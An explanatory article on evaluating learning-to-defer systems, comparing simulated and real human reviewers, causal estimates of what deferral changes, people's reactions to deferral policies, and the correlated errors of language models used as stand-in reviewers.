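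Deferral rates carried over from simulated experts to real people better than accuracy gaps did. The decoupled loss deferred the fewest cases in both tests, and in a larger repeat of the human test it deferred fewer than each rival in at least 44 of 45 matched runs. For a team with few reviewers, that could matter more than half a point of accuracy. The repeat also overturned a poor result for the softmax loss. The classifier trained with it had averaged only 74% accuracy on its own in the original runs with 20 human answers, but never fell below 88% in the repeat.

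A more direct comparison keeps the trained system fixed and changes only the reviewer's answers. The authors of the study of drifting reviewers, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, did this with the three crowd workers whose accuracy over time they had simulated. They replayed each worker's 200 real answers and measured the gain from tracking time:

| Crowd worker's pattern | Gain with simulated answers | Gain with real answers |
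|---|---|---|
| Late collapse | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Temporary lapse | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Gradual change | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The gains are in percentage points, and the last one is too small to distinguish from zero with 200 answers. Each simulated worker was equally accurate on every photograph at a given moment. Real people aren't, so it is encouraging that this simplification made little difference. But the researchers derived the simulated accuracy curves from the same 200 answers they replayed. A new session with the same workers would be a harder test, because they might not tire at the same point again.

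### Measuring what deferral changed

Once a policy is running, a bank can check the simulation's forecast against the real effect of deferral. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) defines this effect as the difference between what happened when a person decided a case and what would have happened if the model had.

If the bank can still run the model on deferred cases, the calculation is simple. A case counts as +1 if the analyst was right and the model would have been wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bank defers 100 of 1,000 applications, the analysts are right on 80 of them and the model would have been right on 60. The average effect on the deferred cases is 20 percentage points. The accuracy of the whole system rises by only 2 points, because

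gain in system accuracy = deferral rate × average effect on deferred cases

When the model's answers to deferred cases aren't available, for example because a company won't give them to an outside auditor, Palomba and colleagues use a *regression discontinuity*, which compares cases on either side of the deferral cut-off. Suppose the model is right on 70% of the cases that narrowly missed being deferred, and people are right on 78% of those that were only just deferred. If the two groups are otherwise alike, deferral adds about 8 points at the cut-off, so the desk would gain accuracy by deferring slightly more. The method assumes that neither the model's accuracy nor the person's would jump at the cut-off, and its estimate applies only to cases near it.

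Palomba and colleagues tried both methods on seven deferral systems and five datasets. Across all the CIFAR-10H photographs, human answers were right only 1.9 percentage points more often than the model's. On the 10% that the best system deferred, the gap was 26.5 points, so the rejector had selected cases where people helped. For galaxy images, deferring more than 30% of cases reduced accuracy, and the apparent gains at lower rates were too uncertain to show an improvement. Regression discontinuity was mostly inconclusive on the real datasets, partly because the test sets were small.

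On chest X-rays, the estimated effect of deferral for men was 26.2 points when the system deferred 20% of cases. For women it was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefited men but not women. That conclusion is too strong, because women may also have benefited.

The framework needs correct answers for the deferred cases, and a bank may not have them. It also assumes that deferring one case doesn't affect the outcome of another, which is false if deferrals tire the reviewers or lengthen a queue.

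### When people react to the policy

A file of simulated decisions is fixed in advance, but people may decide the same case differently under a different policy. Agarwal and colleagues tried to predict such changes and then tested their predictions. In the first stage of their experiment, each participant judged whether 30 statements were true or false after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The researchers measured how often participants were right at each estimated probability.

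When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had followed it. They gave too much weight to their own judgement and put in less effort. The researchers therefore predicted that the best policy would automate the confident cases and leave the uncertain ones to people.

They also allowed for another reaction. People who know which cases reach them should adjust their expectations, even if they never see the AI's estimate. Suppose 1% of applications to a bank are fraudulent, but the average risk among the deferred ones is 20%. An analyst who knows this should be more suspicious of every application she receives, and how suspicious she should be changes if the bank moves its cut-off. Her accuracy on a given application then depends partly on which other applications the bank defers.

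*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tested five policies in its second stage. The researchers published the policies and a plan for 2,000 participants beforehand. Each person judged eight statements under each policy. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results, and the policy predicted to do best did so. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases barely improved the results.

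This validation is unusually good because the researchers predicted the results of new policies and then tested them on people. The participants were members of the public who could search the web and learned the right answer after each statement, whereas a fraud analyst gets much slower feedback, if any. The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told. That assumption would fail if their errors were strongly correlated with the AI's.

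Other reactions are harder to predict. In the galaxy experiment described earlier, people became less accurate on a type of image when they saw too much of it. Palomba and colleagues cite work by Bondi and others on wildlife photographs, where how the system told people about a deferral affected performance. AI assistance may also change what people do with a diagnosis. Patel's *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, a student analysis of Collab-CXR, found that radiologists had higher odds of recommending treatment or follow-up with AI than with only the patient's history.

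Some theorists simulate how people react to the AI. *Who Should Do What?* models a person whose effort depends on the AI's accuracy, but it tests the resulting policy only in numerical experiments.

Testers who collect real answers also need to control when reviewers see the model's output. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, cites evidence that showing annotators a language model's labels can lower their accuracy when the model is wrong. Their answers would then contain the model's mistakes, and errors shared by people and the model would look more common than they are. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what people reveal about themselves in text, annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own judgement. A fraud desk could do the same with a sample of applications, recording each analyst's answer before and after they see the score.

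### Simulations that favour one method

Researchers who propose a new method usually also choose the simulated experts for testing it, and this choice can greatly affect the results. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* reports that, in a synthetic task with 24 largely redundant experts, its decoupled loss achieved 99.3% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for the next best method. In a test with 20 human answers per photograph, the decoupled loss led by half a percentage point.

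Another is the task with the rare specialist whom PiCCE never chose. The specialist is useful on only 15% of cases. On those cases, the specialist is right 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a generalist. One-vs-all and the asymmetric softmax loss perform as well on this task as the decoupled loss.

The paper states that each task targets a particular weakness. The tasks are good evidence that these weaknesses exist, but they don't show how often a real team has a specialist who alone gets some cases right. A tester could find out by counting the cases that only one reviewer on a real panel gets right. If there are almost none, a bank has little reason to choose a method for how it handles rare specialists.

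It also helps to test a method on a simulation built by researchers promoting a different one. The study of drifting reviewers did this in one of its tests on tweets, using a fatigue curve that Zhang and colleagues had designed for their own system. FiFAR offers a similar check because other researchers can test their methods on its simulated analysts, although the best method there depended on the type of analyst.

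### Language models as stand-ins for reviewers

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that large language models often make different mistakes from the human reviewers they are meant to simulate. A model is an attractive substitute for a reviewer because it can answer every case in a test set, and its mistakes depend on the content of each case without anyone having to write a formula.

*Real-World Summarization* (2025) compares how people and language models mark errors in summaries. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, came closest to the human mix of error types, but it often marked different passages. In one comparison, the overlap between two people's marked passages was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the overlap between one of them and Gemma 3 was 0.16. In another, the figures were 0.28 and 0.20. A rejector trained on a simulated reviewer with the right mix of errors in the wrong places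 would learn to defer the wrong cases.

High agreement with people can also be misleading. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), language models sometimes agreed with human annotators more than the humans agreed with each other. The paper still advises against treating the models as substitutes, because the human annotations were unreliable. If two people are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, they agree on 58% of the questions. A model that is always right agrees with each of them on 70%. Its agreement is higher only because it makes no mistakes, so it would imitate either person poorly.

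The Alternative Annotator Test, described in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, has the same limitation. It checks whether a model matches the group's consensus at least as well as an individual person does. That is reasonable if the aim is to produce accurate labels, but a simulated reviewer should depart from the consensus about as often as a real one, and on similar cases.

A team of language models may also have too little variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if both are accurate overall or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Replacing an old model with a better one could therefore make a simulated team less varied.

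Estimates of the overlap differ widely. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with errors correlated at 0.77 reduces error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would, compared with 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2. But some overlap is unavoidable in forecasting, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction.

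*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a much smaller overlap when 15 open models judged whether fixed claims were true. The correlation between their errors was 0.25, within the range given for human forecasters. So language models' mistakes aren't always more alike than people's, and a tester would have to measure the overlap on the task in question.

The risk is greater if language models also supply the reference answers. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) tests a system that defers medical texts to GPT-5 and warns that labels from a related model may favour GPT-5's way of reasoning. Human experts checked 5% of the labels, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. A similar bias arises when a bank judges an analyst by records copied from the analyst's own decisions.

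### What only a simulation can test

Even a perfect record of real decisions would leave some questions about a deferral policy unanswered. For example, a bank can't observe the same analysts on the same day both with everyone present and with a third of the team absent, but Alves and colleagues could make such comparisons with FiFAR.

Simulation can also isolate a cause. In an experiment with photographs of clothing, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* starts with eight simulated specialists and copies them to make teams of 16 and 32. The copies give the same answers as the originals, so only the number of options changes, and the best possible decisions stay the same. Nobody could run this experiment with real people, because no two people give identical answers. The decoupled loss beat the softmax loss in all 36 matched comparisons. Its lead was still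 2.2 to 2.5 points when the classifier and the rejector used separate networks, so a shared network couldn't explain it.

A simulation can forecast the effect of technology that the human participants never used. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the fact-checker in their experiment, the best policy would send far fewer statements to people and be barely more accurate than full automation. This forecast assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one.

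A single plausible simulated team is enough to show that a policy can fail, but success with many simulated teams doesn't guarantee that the policy will work at a particular bank. A small study of the bank's own analysts can narrow the range of teams it needs to simulate. Suppose the study's estimate of the correlation between the analysts' errors and the model's is 0.2, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.3. The bank could then run the simulation across that range. If one policy performs best throughout, the bank doesn't need a more precise estimate to choose. If a different policy becomes best above 0.25, the bank should collect more answers from its analysts before deciding.
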